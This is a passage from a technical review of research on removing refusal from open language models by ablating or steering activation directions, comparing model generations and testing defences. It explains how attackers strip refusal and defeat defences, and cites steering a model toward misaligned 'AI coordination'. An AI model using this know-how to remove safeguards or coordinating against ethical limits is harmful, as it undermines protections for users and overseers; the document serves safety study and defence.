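The OLMo pair fits the ARA developer's account best. The two models originally refused about equally often, but after one direction-based method, OLMo 2 refused 3.6% of the harmful prompts and Olmo 3.1 refused 65.0%. After ARA, both refused between 10% and 14%. We would expect this pattern if the newer training had spread refusal over more directions. The study did not measure that spread, but it cites an experiment on a much smaller OLMo 2 model in which more varied refusal openings in the training data made single-vector ablation less effective.

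In the larger Qwen pair, ARA was the method that lost most of its effect. That result rests on one ARA model of Qwen3.8, which still refused 40.4% of the prompts. A public ARA model made by someone else from the same checkpoint, with the same default settings, refused 26.4%. With that model, the increase in the refusal rate would be about 20 points instead of 34.

Testing a model with only one method can make it seem immune when it is not. Gemma 4 refused 90.1% of the prompts after plain difference-in-means ablation, slightly more than before the edit, but only 0.6% after ARA.

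The Olmo 3.1 result doesn't mean the model is safe from attack either. A public version modified to remove refusal refused 0.7% of the same prompts, compared with 10.8% for the study's best edit, and its average capability stayed within a point of the original's. The study measures how much refusal remains after a limited search, and a more persistent attacker can remove more of it.

### Variation between runs

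The search involves chance, and the study ran each method in full only once on each of the eight larger models. To estimate how much the results would vary, it repeated all ten searches on the small pair with a different random seed. The refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. ARA left 14.2 points more refusal in the newer small model than in the older one with the first seed, but the difference was zero with the second.

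These repeats give a standard deviation of about 9.2 points for a single run and 13 for the difference between two runs. If each model is run only once, a gap between two models needs to exceed roughly 26 points to stand out from run-to-run variation. Averaging over three direction-based methods lowers this threshold.

This treats the variation as the same at every refusal rate, which may be wrong, since a rate near 0% or 100% has less room to move. The study's second model of the variance allows for this. For a refusal rate p, it gives a standard deviation of

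σ(p) = 0.83 · p(1 − p)

Under this model, the standard deviation is about 21 points at a refusal rate of 50% and 4 points at 5%. The Gemma result for ARA fell from 26.6% to 0.6%. The first rate has a standard deviation of about 16 points and the second less than one, so a real change would need to exceed about 32 points to stand out, and the observed change was 26. It narrowly passes under the constant model but fails under this one, as does the Qwen increase for ARA.

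Among the unadjusted changes in the table, only the OLMo increase under direction-based edits stands out under both statistical models. It no longer stands out under the second if the true variation is at the upper end of that model's estimated range. We can't tell from the ten repeats which statistical model is right. The repeats also come from language models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may vary more or less.

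### Why Gemma reverses between prompt sources

Gemma's average increase of 4.7 points combines two opposite results. After direction-based edits, Gemma 4 refused 49.3 points more of the malicious-code requests than Gemma 2, but 6.8 points fewer of the public benchmark prompts. Weighted by the number of prompts,

(200 × 49.3 − 772 × 6.8) / 972 ≈ 4.7

So the sign of the average depends on how many malicious-code requests the test contains. Those requests were compiled for the study from public collections. With the public benchmarks alone, the newer Gemma would have appeared slightly easier to strip.

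Some of this difference existed before any editing. The unedited Gemma 4's refusal rate was 27 points higher than Gemma 2's on the malicious-code requests and 5.7 points lower on the public prompts. The starting rates don't explain the remaining difference of about 22 points on malicious code.

One possible reason is that refusal of malicious code relies partly on its own direction, which a vector computed from general harmful requests can miss. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*. They computed a separate refusal direction for each type of harm in five other models. The directions for violence and illegal goods were nearly the same, with a cosine of 0.94, while the cybersecurity direction had cosines of only 0.56 to 0.70 with the others.

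They also edited Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, using a direction computed only from cybersecurity prompts. On their own test set, its refusal rate for cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7%, while it still refused every request for explicit content. The effect was weaker on prompts from public benchmarks, where its refusal rate for cybercrime requests fell from 88% to 51%. Nobody has tested whether Gemma 4 also separates malicious code from other kinds of harmful request.

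### Starting refusal and architecture

A newer model may refuse more after editing only because it refused more before. The newer Mistral Small refused 17.9 points more than its predecessor before editing and 1.2 points less after direction-based edits, so the edits removed more refusal from the newer model. In both Qwen pairs, the newer model refused more than the older one by about the same margin before and after direction-based edits.

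As with base and aligned models, it is fairer to compare the share of original refusals that survived. Under direction-based edits, that share was 43 percentage points higher in Olmo 3.1 than in OLMo 2. It was 13.5 points higher in the newer small Qwen than in the older one, though the margin of error includes zero. In the other three pairs, it changed by 7 points or less in either direction.

Architecture could also make an edit fail for reasons unrelated to safety training. In the Gemma and OLMo models, the output of each edited matrix goes through a normalisation step that multiplies every coordinate by its own learned factor before the result enters the residual stream. This step can reintroduce some of the refusal direction that the edit removed. For example, if the refusal direction is r = (1, 1)/√2, the edited matrix might write (1, −1), which has no component along r. With learned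 factors of 2 and 1, the stream receives a multiple of (2, −1), which has a component along r.

The study corrected only one of the direction-based methods for this leak. Refusal then fell by a further 20 points in Gemma 4 and 7.5 in Olmo 3.1, but by only 4 and 3 points in their predecessors. With this method, the gap between the two OLMo releases shrank from 61 points to 57, so the leak explains little of it. In Gemma, the correction made refusal clearly easier to remove from the newer model than from the older one. But it also lowered Gemma 4's average capability by 21 points, so some of the extra compliance may come from damage to the model.

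The paired models also differ in training data, depth and size, and the newer small Qwen is little more than half the size of the older one. Nobody has validated the judge, WildGuard, against human labels on edited models. WildGuard and OLMo also come from the same developer, and OLMo's training data includes about 50,000 prompts from the dataset used to train WildGuard. With a second judge from a different developer, the OLMo increase was 32.3 points instead of 36.9, so the choice of judge doesn't seem to explain the increase.

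### Susceptibility across 24 models

Surveys of many models lack matched pairs but cover more developers. Hadetskyi and colleagues applied the same ablation procedure to 24 open models, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, and counted refusals using a list of phrases. Model size did not predict how much refusal fell. It fell by up to 38.9 points in Qwen3-8B but only 1.4 in Qwen3-14B. It fell by 22.8 points in Kimi K2 and did not fall in Mistral Large, which has about an eighth as many parameters as Kimi K2.

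Their ratings don't show a steady trend across generations either. They rate newer Llama models as less susceptible, with Llama 3.1 8B highly susceptible, Llama 3.3 70B partly susceptible and Llama 4 Scout resistant. But the newer models are also larger, and Llama 4 switched to a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. DeepSeek's V2-Lite and its much larger successor V3 are both rated highly susceptible.

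Hadetskyi and colleagues call the type of safety training the strongest predictor. Refusal fell by a median of about 30 points in models trained mainly with DPO and typically by 5 to 8 points in models trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. But all the GRPO models are Qwen3 models, and the mainly-DPO models are two Phi models and one OLMo model, so the difference could come from the developer instead of the training method. Young also found that Zephyr-7B, the only model aligned with DPO alone, refused the fewest requests after steering, 2 in 100. But its developers trained it without explicit attention to safety, so it may have refused few requests before steering too.

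"Resistant" here may only mean that this procedure failed. The survey found no susceptibility in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small, but in the five-pair study a direction-based edit cut refusal in a closely related release of the same size from 73.6% to 4.0%. The difference may come from the prompts used to compute the vector. Hadetskyi and colleagues contrasted cyberattack requests with harmless questions on the same topics, and *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites another experiment in which topic-matched prompts produced no working refusal direction. Hadetskyi and colleagues acknowledge that other tools can remove refusal from models such as Mistral Large, though those tools remove it across all types of harm.

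The survey's labels aren't fully consistent, either. The text describes GLM-4.7 as "fully resistant", but the list of models has it as partly susceptible. The text also describes a collapse of refusal in Gemma-3-27B, but an appendix gives a drop of only about 13 points.

### Safety built in during pretraining

Checkpoints from one training project allow a cleaner comparison, because size and architecture stay fixed. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested six versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The versions differ in the safety measures applied to their pretraining data. One was trained on unfiltered data and another only on text that classifiers rated safe. The other four add unsafe text rewritten as educational or cautionary material, either alone or with tags that mark harmful content, example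 refusals, or both.

They ablated a direction from each version and gave each one 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, with ChatGPT-5 as the main judge. The version with every measure kept most of its refusals and changed least. The version with rewritten text but no tags or example refusals had the highest refusal rate on harmful prompts before ablation, but lost many of those refusals afterward. This is further evidence that a model's refusal rate does little to predict how well its refusal will survive an edit.

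Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining several measures spreads safety through the model, while training on refusals alone leaves it fragile. But they did not measure this spread, and they had no version trained on refusals alone. They always added the example refusals to filtered and rewritten data, where the refusals reduced the effect of the attack.

Their description of how they found the direction raises a larger doubt. They subtract the average harmful activation from the harmful examples and the average harmless activation from the harmless ones, then take the direction in which the remaining activations vary most. Subtracting both averages removes the difference between them, which is what defines the refusal direction. The resulting direction could point almost anywhere, much as Im and Li warned about directions of greatest variance. Refusals fell in several models, so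 the ablation removed something relevant there, but a version that kept refusing may just have relied on a direction that the ablation missed.

The same doubt applies to their finding that Qwen3 lost no refusals. With other procedures, Qwen3-8B was among the most susceptible models in the 24-model survey, and it refused only 25 of 100 harmful requests after Young's edit.

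## Measurements of where fine-tuning puts refusal

After comparing models before and after training, several groups of researchers have suggested, but not tested, that some kinds of training spread refusal more widely inside a model than others. Other researchers have looked for refusal directly by removing attention heads, copying weights between models, or comparing the refusal directions of models with different training.

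### Two forms of the distribution hypothesis

The distribution hypothesis is that fine-tuning changes how widely a behaviour is spread inside a model. It has two opposed forms. In one, fine-tuning spreads the behaviour so widely that a localised intervention misses most of it and only a global vector affects all of it. In the other, fine-tuning concentrates the behaviour until one direction controls it, so a single vector is enough.

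The name isn't established, and none of the studies discussed below uses it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* comes closest to the idea. It proposes that safety would be harder to bypass if training spread it over more attention heads.

We can't tell which form is right from a successful attack with a global vector, because we would expect the attack to succeed under either. Both could be right, since a behaviour can be spread out in one sense and concentrated in another. Refusal might depend on many components of the model (heads, MLP blocks or whole layers) or only a few, on many directions in activation space or just one, and on the activations at many token positions or at one.

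### An example with 32 heads

In a hypothetical model, 32 heads each write 0.5 along the refusal direction r, for a total of 16, and the model refuses if the total is at least 10. An attacker would have to remove 13 heads to stop it from refusing. If four heads wrote 4 each instead, the total would be the same, but removing two of them would end refusal by reducing the total to 8.

Ablating r from the residual stream leaves 0 in both cases. Spreading refusal over heads therefore protects against an attacker who removes heads, but not against one who removes the direction the heads share.

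Spreading refusal over directions can protect against a global vector, but this depends on how later layers use the directions. Suppose that the heads divide the 16 equally among three directions at right angles, r₁, r₂ and r₃, and that the model refuses if the three amounts add up to at least 10. Ablating r₁ leaves 10.7, so refusal survives. But a layer that adds the three amounts is really reading along one direction,

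u = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃) / √3

and ablating u leaves a sum of 0. The model was only safe from an attacker who had found the wrong direction.

The protection is stronger if each direction can cause refusal by itself and different requests use different directions. If a request has all 16 on r₁, ablating u leaves 16 × (1 − 1/3) = 10.7 there, which is still enough for refusal. The attacker would have to ablate all three directions.

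Token positions matter less for an attack that uses a global vector, because the vector acts at every token and so reaches the refusal signal wherever it appears.

### Attention heads and dropout

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* provides much of the evidence that refusal is concentrated in a few heads. Its researchers gave 50 harmful requests to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each request they scored every head by

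s = |o · r|

where o is what the head writes to the residual stream at the last token of the request and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length one. They then masked the highest-scoring heads and had Llama Guard 3 judge the answers.

Masking a moderate number of heads made harmful answers much more common. In one example, Llama-3 gave detailed harmful instructions with 50 heads masked, about 5% of its 1,024. With around 200 masked, the models wrote very short or incoherent text. Qwen replied that it was not sure what the user meant, in 4% of cases with 100 heads masked and in 46% with 200. The results at the higher counts therefore partly reflect damage to the models. The score also ignores the sign of o · r, so a head pushing against refusal could rank as highly as one pushing towards it.

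The same researchers then tried to spread safety across more attention heads by using dropout. They fine-tuned each model on its own responses to 256 harmful instructions while randomly switching off half of the heads, on average, and doubling the output of the rest. For harmless instructions, they left every head on to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

The invented model shows why this might work. With refusal in four heads, dropout leaves one head or none in 5 out of 16 cases, which brings the total below 10, so refusal would fail about 31% of the time during training. With refusal in 32 heads, the total falls below 10 only about 1% of the time. Gradient descent would therefore tend to favor spreading refusal across many heads.

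After this training, harmful answers increased much more slowly as the researchers masked more heads, and jailbreak prompts rarely worked on three of the four models. This is direct evidence that fine-tuning can spread refusal across components. However, the main comparison was with the original models, not with models given the same extra safety training without dropout, so some of the improvement may come from the training examples.

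The main experiments also didn't test a vector in the residual stream. If all the heads still write along r, ablating r should work as well as before. The training could have changed the directions too, but masking heads can't show whether it did.

*Attention Is Where You Attack* removed 20 safety heads, chosen because they attended most to the system prompt, and refusal barely changed. This seems to contradict the concentration result, but those heads read the safety instructions and may not be the ones that write the refusal signal.

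*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) also found no single head that refusal depends on. Switching off each of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B in turn never lowered the refusal rate. In Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model, the paper tested removing the attention output of one layer at a time. Only the first of the 40 layers made a clear difference. Removing its attention output lowered refusal from 100% to 69% on 16 requests, but also made the model's text less varied. That layer probably does general early processing.

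These results fit together if refusal uses more than a handful of heads but far fewer than all of them. Enough of the signal would then survive removing one head, or 20 that may be the wrong ones, but not removing 50 well-chosen ones. None of these experiments ranked heads in a base model for comparison, so they suggest where refusal is after alignment but don't show whether alignment training concentrated it or spread it out.

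### MLP blocks and neurons

Attention heads may not be the main part of the model that carries refusal. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted weights between models to find out which ones carry refusal with them. In both model families tested, the MLP blocks carried most of it, especially those near the middle of the network. This supports the view that refusal is concentrated in certain components rather than spread evenly across the model. The paper notes that a transplant shows where a model stores the information needed for refusal, but not how the model computes with it.

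*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites two studies that narrow refusal down further. In one, 5% of neurons, the individual units inside a network, accounted for over 90% of the causal effect on safety. In the other, a single neuron was sufficient to bypass safety. The second result doesn't mean that refusal is located in one neuron, because a neuron whose output strongly opposes refusal could cancel a signal that many other components produced.

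Steering itself may also work mostly through a few components, even when the vector is added to the whole residual stream. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) traced how refusal vectors built by different methods affect the rest of the model and found that they work through a shared circuit. The vectors act mainly on MLP blocks and on attention values, the content that heads copy between tokens.

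### Safeguards in different layers

*Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) studied refusal across the layers of Llama 2 13B Chat, using 100 harmful requests that another model had reworded to sound less suspicious. Without any intervention, Llama answered, or showed willingness to answer, 39% of them.

To find out which layers stop the model from answering, researchers passed its activation at an intermediate layer straight to the final layer while it generated the first token of its reply, skipping the layers in between. Skipping from the best single layer produced answers to 40% of the requests. The rate was about 55% when a request counted as answered if skipping from any of the later layers worked.

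Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that safeguards are "distributed across layers" and that different layers stop different requests. They also call the safeguards local, meaning that safety training adds checks at particular layers without removing harmful content from earlier ones. This favours the view that the safeguards are spread over components, but the evidence is not strong. The best layer alone barely beat the baseline, and the combined figure counts about a dozen chances per request. That figure would rise in the same way if disturbing the first token changed the outcome more or less at random.

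The study is better known for its steering results. The researchers built vectors for how the model represents the user, for example as selfish or altruistic. Subtracting the "selfish user" vector raised the response rate from 39% to 52%, while subtracting a refusal vector raised it to only about 42%.

The second result is more likely due to a poor vector than to the lack of a single direction that controls refusal. Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones, while Ghandeharioun and colleagues contrasted "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model sees fit to respond. Vectors made from such answers pick up the wording and the answer format as well as the meaning. In the early layers, their refusal vector was very similar to their vector for *fulfilling* requests, which should be its opposite.

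The persona vectors may work by changing how the model interprets a request. When the researchers had the model describe a steered request in its own words, its description gave the user more innocent motives, such as wanting misinformation for a fictional study. Every later layer receives this changed interpretation, so one vector could weaken several safeguards at once, even ones that are in different layers and stop different requests. In that case, spreading safeguards over layers would do little to protect against a global vector.

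### Four heads that worked better than a whole layer

Steering a few attention heads can work where steering a whole layer fails. Earlier researchers added a vector to a whole layer of Llama 2 but failed to steer it towards "AI coordination", which means cooperating with other AI systems at the expense of ethical limits. Darm and Riccardi (2025), in *Head-Specific Intervention Can Induce Misaligned AI Coordination in Large Language Models*, succeeded by steering only four attention heads in the 7-billion-parameter chat model.

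Darm and Riccardi chose attention heads by steering each one in turn on a few multiple-choice questions and recording how often the model switched to the coordinating answer. On 100 further questions, steering the best four heads together produced that answer 92% of the time, about as often as fine-tuning the model on 100 examples did. The best single head reached 81%. The method from *Inference-Time Intervention*, which selects the heads that best separate the two kinds of answer, reached only 51%, so a head can contain information about a behaviour without having much influence on it.

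They conclude that a few heads encode this behaviour, which favours concentration over components. The result also counts against the claim that only a global vector can reach a behaviour after fine-tuning. But it doesn't show that a global vector *couldn't* have worked. If head i outputs zᵢ, a matrix Wᵢ writes this output to the residual stream, and the experimenter adds a fixed vector θᵢ to it, the stream becomes

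x + Σ Wᵢ(zᵢ + θᵢ) = (x + Σ Wᵢzᵢ) + Σ Wᵢθᵢ

The last term is a fixed vector, so steering a head by addition is the same as adding Wᵢθᵢ to the whole residual stream after that layer. The earlier layer-wide attempts failed with the vectors they used, and Darm and Riccardi's search found better ones. Their four heads are also in four different layers, while the layer-wide method steers only one layer.

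*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar advantage for small interventions at the level of neurons. Changing fewer than 0.1% of neurons made three instruction-tuned models perform 12 tasks better than ordinary steering vectors did. The behaviour was therefore concentrated in a small set of neurons, though these were spread over many layers. Neither study tested refusal, which has had far more safety training than most tasks and may be laid out differently.

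### Token positions

Alignment also seems to concentrate refusal at certain tokens. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety study, notes that *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* took its harmfulness direction from the instruction and its refusal direction from a token just after the instruction. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews work by Qi and colleagues, who found that safety behaviour depended heavily on the first few tokens of the reply. A model forced to begin with a cooperative phrase often continues cooperatively.

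This supports the view that refusal is concentrated in the opening tokens of a response, but it is not confined to them. On Llama-3.1-8B, the vector trained on one example succeeded about three times as often as a forced cooperative opening. The model must have been able to refuse even after a cooperative opening, and the vector removed much of that ability too.

An intervention at a single token could miss this later refusal, but a global vector doesn't because it is still applied while the model writes the rest of its answer.

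### Latent adversarial training

For a global vector, what matters most is how refusal is spread over directions. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*. They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat: the original and two that they fine-tuned further with adversarial training, in which an algorithm searches for small disturbances that make the model misbehave and the model learns to behave well despite them. One fine-tuned version received the disturbances in its token embeddings, the activations that enter the first layer. The other received them in the residual stream at a later layer, which is called latent adversarial training.

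To measure how concentrated refusal was, the researchers took 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and computed the difference in activations for each pair. Singular value decomposition then finds the direction that accounts for the most variation among these differences, then the next at right angles to it, and so on. Direction k accounts for a share

σₖ² / Σ σⱼ²

of the total, where σₖ is its singular value. They also computed a refusal direction for each model in the usual way, ablated it, and gave the model 520 harmful requests.

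| Version | First direction's share | Second direction's share | Refusals left after ablating its own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Adversarial training on embeddings | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| Latent adversarial training | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

Latent adversarial training concentrated refusal in two directions, which together account for about 74% of the variation. The researchers had expected noise inside the model to disperse refusal. The embedding version made refusal in the same model slightly less concentrated and kept about twice as many refusals after ablation. Neither form of the distribution hypothesis therefore holds for fine-tuning in general.

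The model with latent adversarial training withstood directions taken from the other two versions better than they did, because its refusal was more concentrated. But its own direction worked better than theirs on all three models. Resistance to other models' directions therefore gives very little protection against an attacker who has the weights and can compute the model's own direction.

Abbas and colleagues say that latent adversarial training made the model more vulnerable to its own vector. The resulting model was clearly more vulnerable than the embedding version, but only by 3.5 points compared with the original model. That second difference could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 2.4 points if the two rates are treated as independent samples of 520 requests. The pattern also comes from three versions of one small model. The shares measure variation between harmful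 and harmless requests, and some of that variation has nothing to do with refusal.

### Different kinds of refusal

Researchers disagree about whether a single direction controls refusal. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists several rival accounts, including a "concept cone", which is a continuous family of directions that can all control refusal, and a set of safety directions at right angles to each other.

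*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 kinds of non-compliance in three chat models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some were safety refusals, such as declining requests for hate speech or help with crime. In others, the model couldn't do the task, the request was incomplete, or the user treated the model as a person. For each kind, the researchers computed a direction from 32 requests that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones.

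In Gemma, most pairs of directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were almost at right angles. But with few exceptions, adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse nearly everything. The directions differed mainly in how they made the models refuse. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, the model stressed that it was not human, and with some of the safety directions it gave moral objections.

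This similarity is not very informative, because the researchers reported results at steering strengths where refusal was close to its maximum, and two quite different directions can both push a model that far. Ablation distinguishes the directions better. The table gives the percentage of initially refused requests, across all categories, that each model stopped refusing under ablation, as judged by WildGuard.

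| Direction ablated | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Range over all 11 single directions | 0.9% to 73.5% | 14.1% to 39.1% | 0.0% to 14.1% |
| Direction from a mixture of all 11 | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Ablating a single one of the 11 directions mostly worked badly, while ablating one direction computed from a mixture of requests worked well. A shared component would explain both results. Suppose the 11 directions have length one and a cosine of 0.5 with each other because they all contain the same component u. Each direction then has a cosine of √0.5, or about 0.71, with u, so ablating one removes about half of the signal along u. The average of all 11 has a cosine of about 0.96 with u, so ablating it removes about 92%. The model might still refuse with half of the signal left, but probably not with 8%.

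The result partly supports both forms. Refusal has many directions, but they overlap enough for one well-chosen direction to remove most of it, so defenders can't count on the variety of refusals to stop a single vector. Between 13% and 31% of refusals survived the mixed direction, which suggests that refusing some requests also depends on something more specific.

Some of the low figures for single directions may reflect poor estimates of those directions. Joad and colleagues report that ablating the general safety direction sharply reduced refusals on several sets of safety requests, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% for Gemma across the combined set. Arditi and colleagues also removed most refusals from Qwen-7B with one direction, estimated from 128 requests of each kind instead of 32.

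### Refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety

Differences in topic could also make refusal directions look more distinct than they are. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 213 sets of four matched questions. In each set, the model should refuse one question because it can't know the answer and another because answering would be harmful. The other two are nearly identical to these but harmless and answerable.

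They computed one direction for each kind of refusal by subtracting the matched questions. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. This is higher than most of the cosines in Joad and colleagues' study, as we would expect if topic accounted for some of the difference between directions in that study.

Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction, scaled to length one, lies along a common direction. This isn't additional evidence, because it follows from the cosines. For two vectors of length one with cosine c, the projection on the direction halfway between them is always

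√((1 + c) / 2)

which gives 0.92 for c = 0.70 and 0.95 for c = 0.79.

The overlap is asymmetrical. A classifier trained on activations to detect safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. A safety direction may therefore better capture what the two kinds of refusal share.

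Three of the six models were versions that the researchers had fine-tuned further on both kinds of refusal. The cosine fell slightly after this training in all three, from 0.79 to 0.75 in Llama and Qwen and from 0.71 to 0.70 in Gemma. Few measurements compare the same model before and after refusal training. This one suggests that refusal became slightly more spread across directions, but the changes are small and most of the overlap remained.

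### Fine-tuning that amounts to one vector

Some fine-tuning concentrates a behaviour almost entirely in one vector. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied models that learn a general idea from facts scattered through their training examples. The models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of extra weights. In many cases, these weights did little more than add the same steering vector to every activation. If alignment training worked like this, subtracting one vector would undo it.

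*Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces* reports that training on one narrow subject changes a model's activations even on unrelated text, clearly enough to reveal the subject. Mixing in unrelated chat data weakened the signal. The post warns that models with such narrow training may not be realistic examples of broader training. Alignment training is much broader, so the same warning applies to treating refusal training as one added vector.

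### Refusal that returns without reversing the edit

If refusal depended entirely on one direction, a model that lost this direction could recover refusal only by regaining it. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* by removing or weakening the refusal direction in the weights of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then fine-tuning the models on ordinary data. Refusals made up about 0.1% of the supervised fine-tuning examples.

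Before the edit, the models refused 90% of harmful requests on average, and after it they refused 6%. Supervised fine-tuning raised the average to 61%, with results ranging from 45% in Llama-3-8B to 86% in Qwen3-14B. SOLAR-10.7B returned to its original level. A separate run of reinforcement learning left the average at 7%. The two runs used different data, and only the supervised data included written refusals, so the results don't show that one training method restores refusal better than the other.

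To find out whether supervised fine-tuning had reversed the edit, Glass and colleagues measured how strongly the weights could write along the refusal direction r at each stage. If W is the original weight matrix, W′ the edited one and W″ the matrix after fine-tuning, the share of the edit that training restored is

ρ = (‖rᵀW″‖ − ‖rᵀW′‖) / (‖rᵀW‖ − ‖rᵀW′‖)

A value of 0 means the edit is intact, and 1 means the weights can write along r as strongly as before the edit. The average across all 20 runs, including reinforcement learning and runs that edited the length of answers instead of refusal, was 0.004. For refusal edits followed by supervised fine-tuning, where refusal returned, the average was about 0.01.

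The models therefore seem to have recovered refusal through another mechanism. This supports the version of the hypothesis in which fine-tuning spreads refusal. The new mechanism may use other directions, which a single global vector could miss. If attackers strip refusal from a model and then train it further, some of the refusal could return, and ablating the original direction again might not remove it.

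Glass and colleagues predict that the original direction no longer controls refusal, but they didn't test this by ablating it again after fine-tuning. ρ compares the size of the weights and doesn't measure the signal that harmful requests produce in them, so a small change could restore much of that signal if it closely matched the activations from harmful requests. Fine-tuning did change the weights 2.9 times as much along r as along random directions, though mostly not in a way that rebuilt the old pattern. The models could still be producing a refusal signal along r. Measuring r·h on harmful requests before and after fine-tuning would show whether they are.

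## Tests of defences against global vectors

Defenders can strengthen refusal in a few attention heads, layers or neurons, or they can retrain the model to refuse even after losing its refusal direction. Localised defences take little compute and change little else in the model. They may also target the right places, since Gu and colleagues found that successful perturbations cluster around particular "fragile" layers. But they may not stop a global vector, because it acts on everything the defended part writes to the residual stream.

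### What ablation leaves of a localised defence

Suppose that a defender trains one attention head to write a strong refusal signal. Its output has a part along the refusal direction r and a part u at right angles to r:

c·r + u

If an attacker ablates r throughout the model, the stream receives only

(I − rrᵀ)(c·r + u) = u

The size of c makes no difference, so a head that writes 100 units along r contributes no more refusal than one that writes 1. The same calculation applies to a defended neuron or layer.

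The defence can survive in two ways. Later layers may use u to produce a refusal, or a later component may write a new signal along r after the attacker's last edit. The second way fails if the attacker ablates r after every layer, or from every matrix that writes to the residual stream, because no later component can then restore the signal.

A defence that relies on u works only if the attacker can't measure u. The simplest adaptive attack is to recompute the difference of averages on the defended model. If the head writes c·r + u on every harmful request and nothing on harmless ones, that difference is c·r + u, and ablating its direction removes both parts. The defence does better if u varies between requests. If the values of u average to zero, the difference of averages is still c·r, and ablating it leaves each request's u in place.

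A defence also has to be in the weights to protect an open model. If it is software that edits activations while the model runs, anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. Such software can still help on a hosted model, where the operator decides what runs and in what order. For example, a service that accepts steering vectors from customers could apply its defence after the customer's vector.

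### Refusal added at one layer or at selected tokens

One such defence adds the refusal direction at a single layer, so that h becomes h + βr. Ablating r afterwards gives

(I − rrᵀ)(h + βr) = (I − rrᵀ)h

which is what the attacker would get from the undefended model. The defence does more against activation addition. An attacker who subtracts αr leaves (β − α)r, and so has to steer β units harder to get the same result, with more risk of incoherent output. It could also offset trait vectors that weaken refusal by accident. But adding r to every request would make the model refuse harmless ones, so a practical version has to detect harmful requests first.

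Token-selective steering makes the same addition only at chosen tokens, which disturbs the rest of the text less. Ablation at every token removes this defence too. The defence protects against subtraction only at the chosen tokens.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, surveyed how researchers had tested earlier defences. Their survey lists AlphaSteer and conditional activation steering, which both steer a model towards refusal as it runs, as baselines in a test against ablation. For latent adversarial training, it lists no ablation test in the original evaluation, which used jailbreak prompts among other attacks. The main experiments on head dropout didn't include an ablation test either.

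A defence that resists prompt attacks can still fail against activation steering. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked a version of Llama-3-8B that had undergone latent adversarial training. Adversarial suffixes succeeded on 2% of harmful requests and forcing the response to open cooperatively succeeded on none, but ablating the refusal direction succeeded on 91%.

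Gu and colleagues tested their localised defence, layer-wise adversarial patch training, against vectors. They collected 4,862 successful single-layer perturbations from eight models. The method fine-tunes a model on part of this collection while perturbing its fragile layers, so that it learns to behave safely despite the perturbations. They report that this made models more robust to held-out attacks without harming general performance.

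The held-out attacks come from the same collection as the training attacks. A model could learn to withstand perturbations at one layer and still stop refusing when an attacker ablates r at every layer. It would keep refusing under that attack only if training had made its refusal depend on something other than r, and single-layer perturbations can't test for that.

### Decoys in MLP neurons

Since the attacker has to measure the refusal direction, a defender can also interfere with the measurement. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, do this by rewiring a few MLP neurons that contribute little to the model's output. Each rewired neuron reads a, the strength of the refusal signal, and writes a decoy along a direction at right angles to r. The size of the decoy is proportional to

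βa²σ(βa)

where β is a positive constant and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. For a large positive a, this grows roughly as the square of the refusal signal, and for a negative a it stays small. Harmful requests therefore produce large decoys and harmless ones don't, so the decoys dominate the difference of averages.

The neurons start with random decoy directions, which an optimiser then adjusts. At each step it simulates the attack on the defended model, then changes the decoys so that the attack affects the model's output less. Other parts of the objective keep the model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The rest of the weights stay fixed, and one run takes about two minutes on a single data-centre GPU. On Llama-3-8B, random decoys lowered the attack success rate only from 85.1% to 72.3%, while optimised ones lowered it to 1.8%.

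Suppose a harmful request adds 1 unit along r and the decoys add 10 units along a perpendicular direction. The attacker's estimate then points along (1, 10), almost entirely towards the decoy. Ablating this direction from a refusal signal of (1, 0), with no decoy present, leaves 99% of the signal.

But if the activation still contains the refusal signal and the decoy in the estimated proportion, (1, 10), the same ablation removes both. The defence therefore works only if the proportion changes. It can change between requests, because the decoy grows faster than the refusal signal. It may also change between layers, if ablation in early layers weakens decoys that were present when the attacker estimated the proportion.

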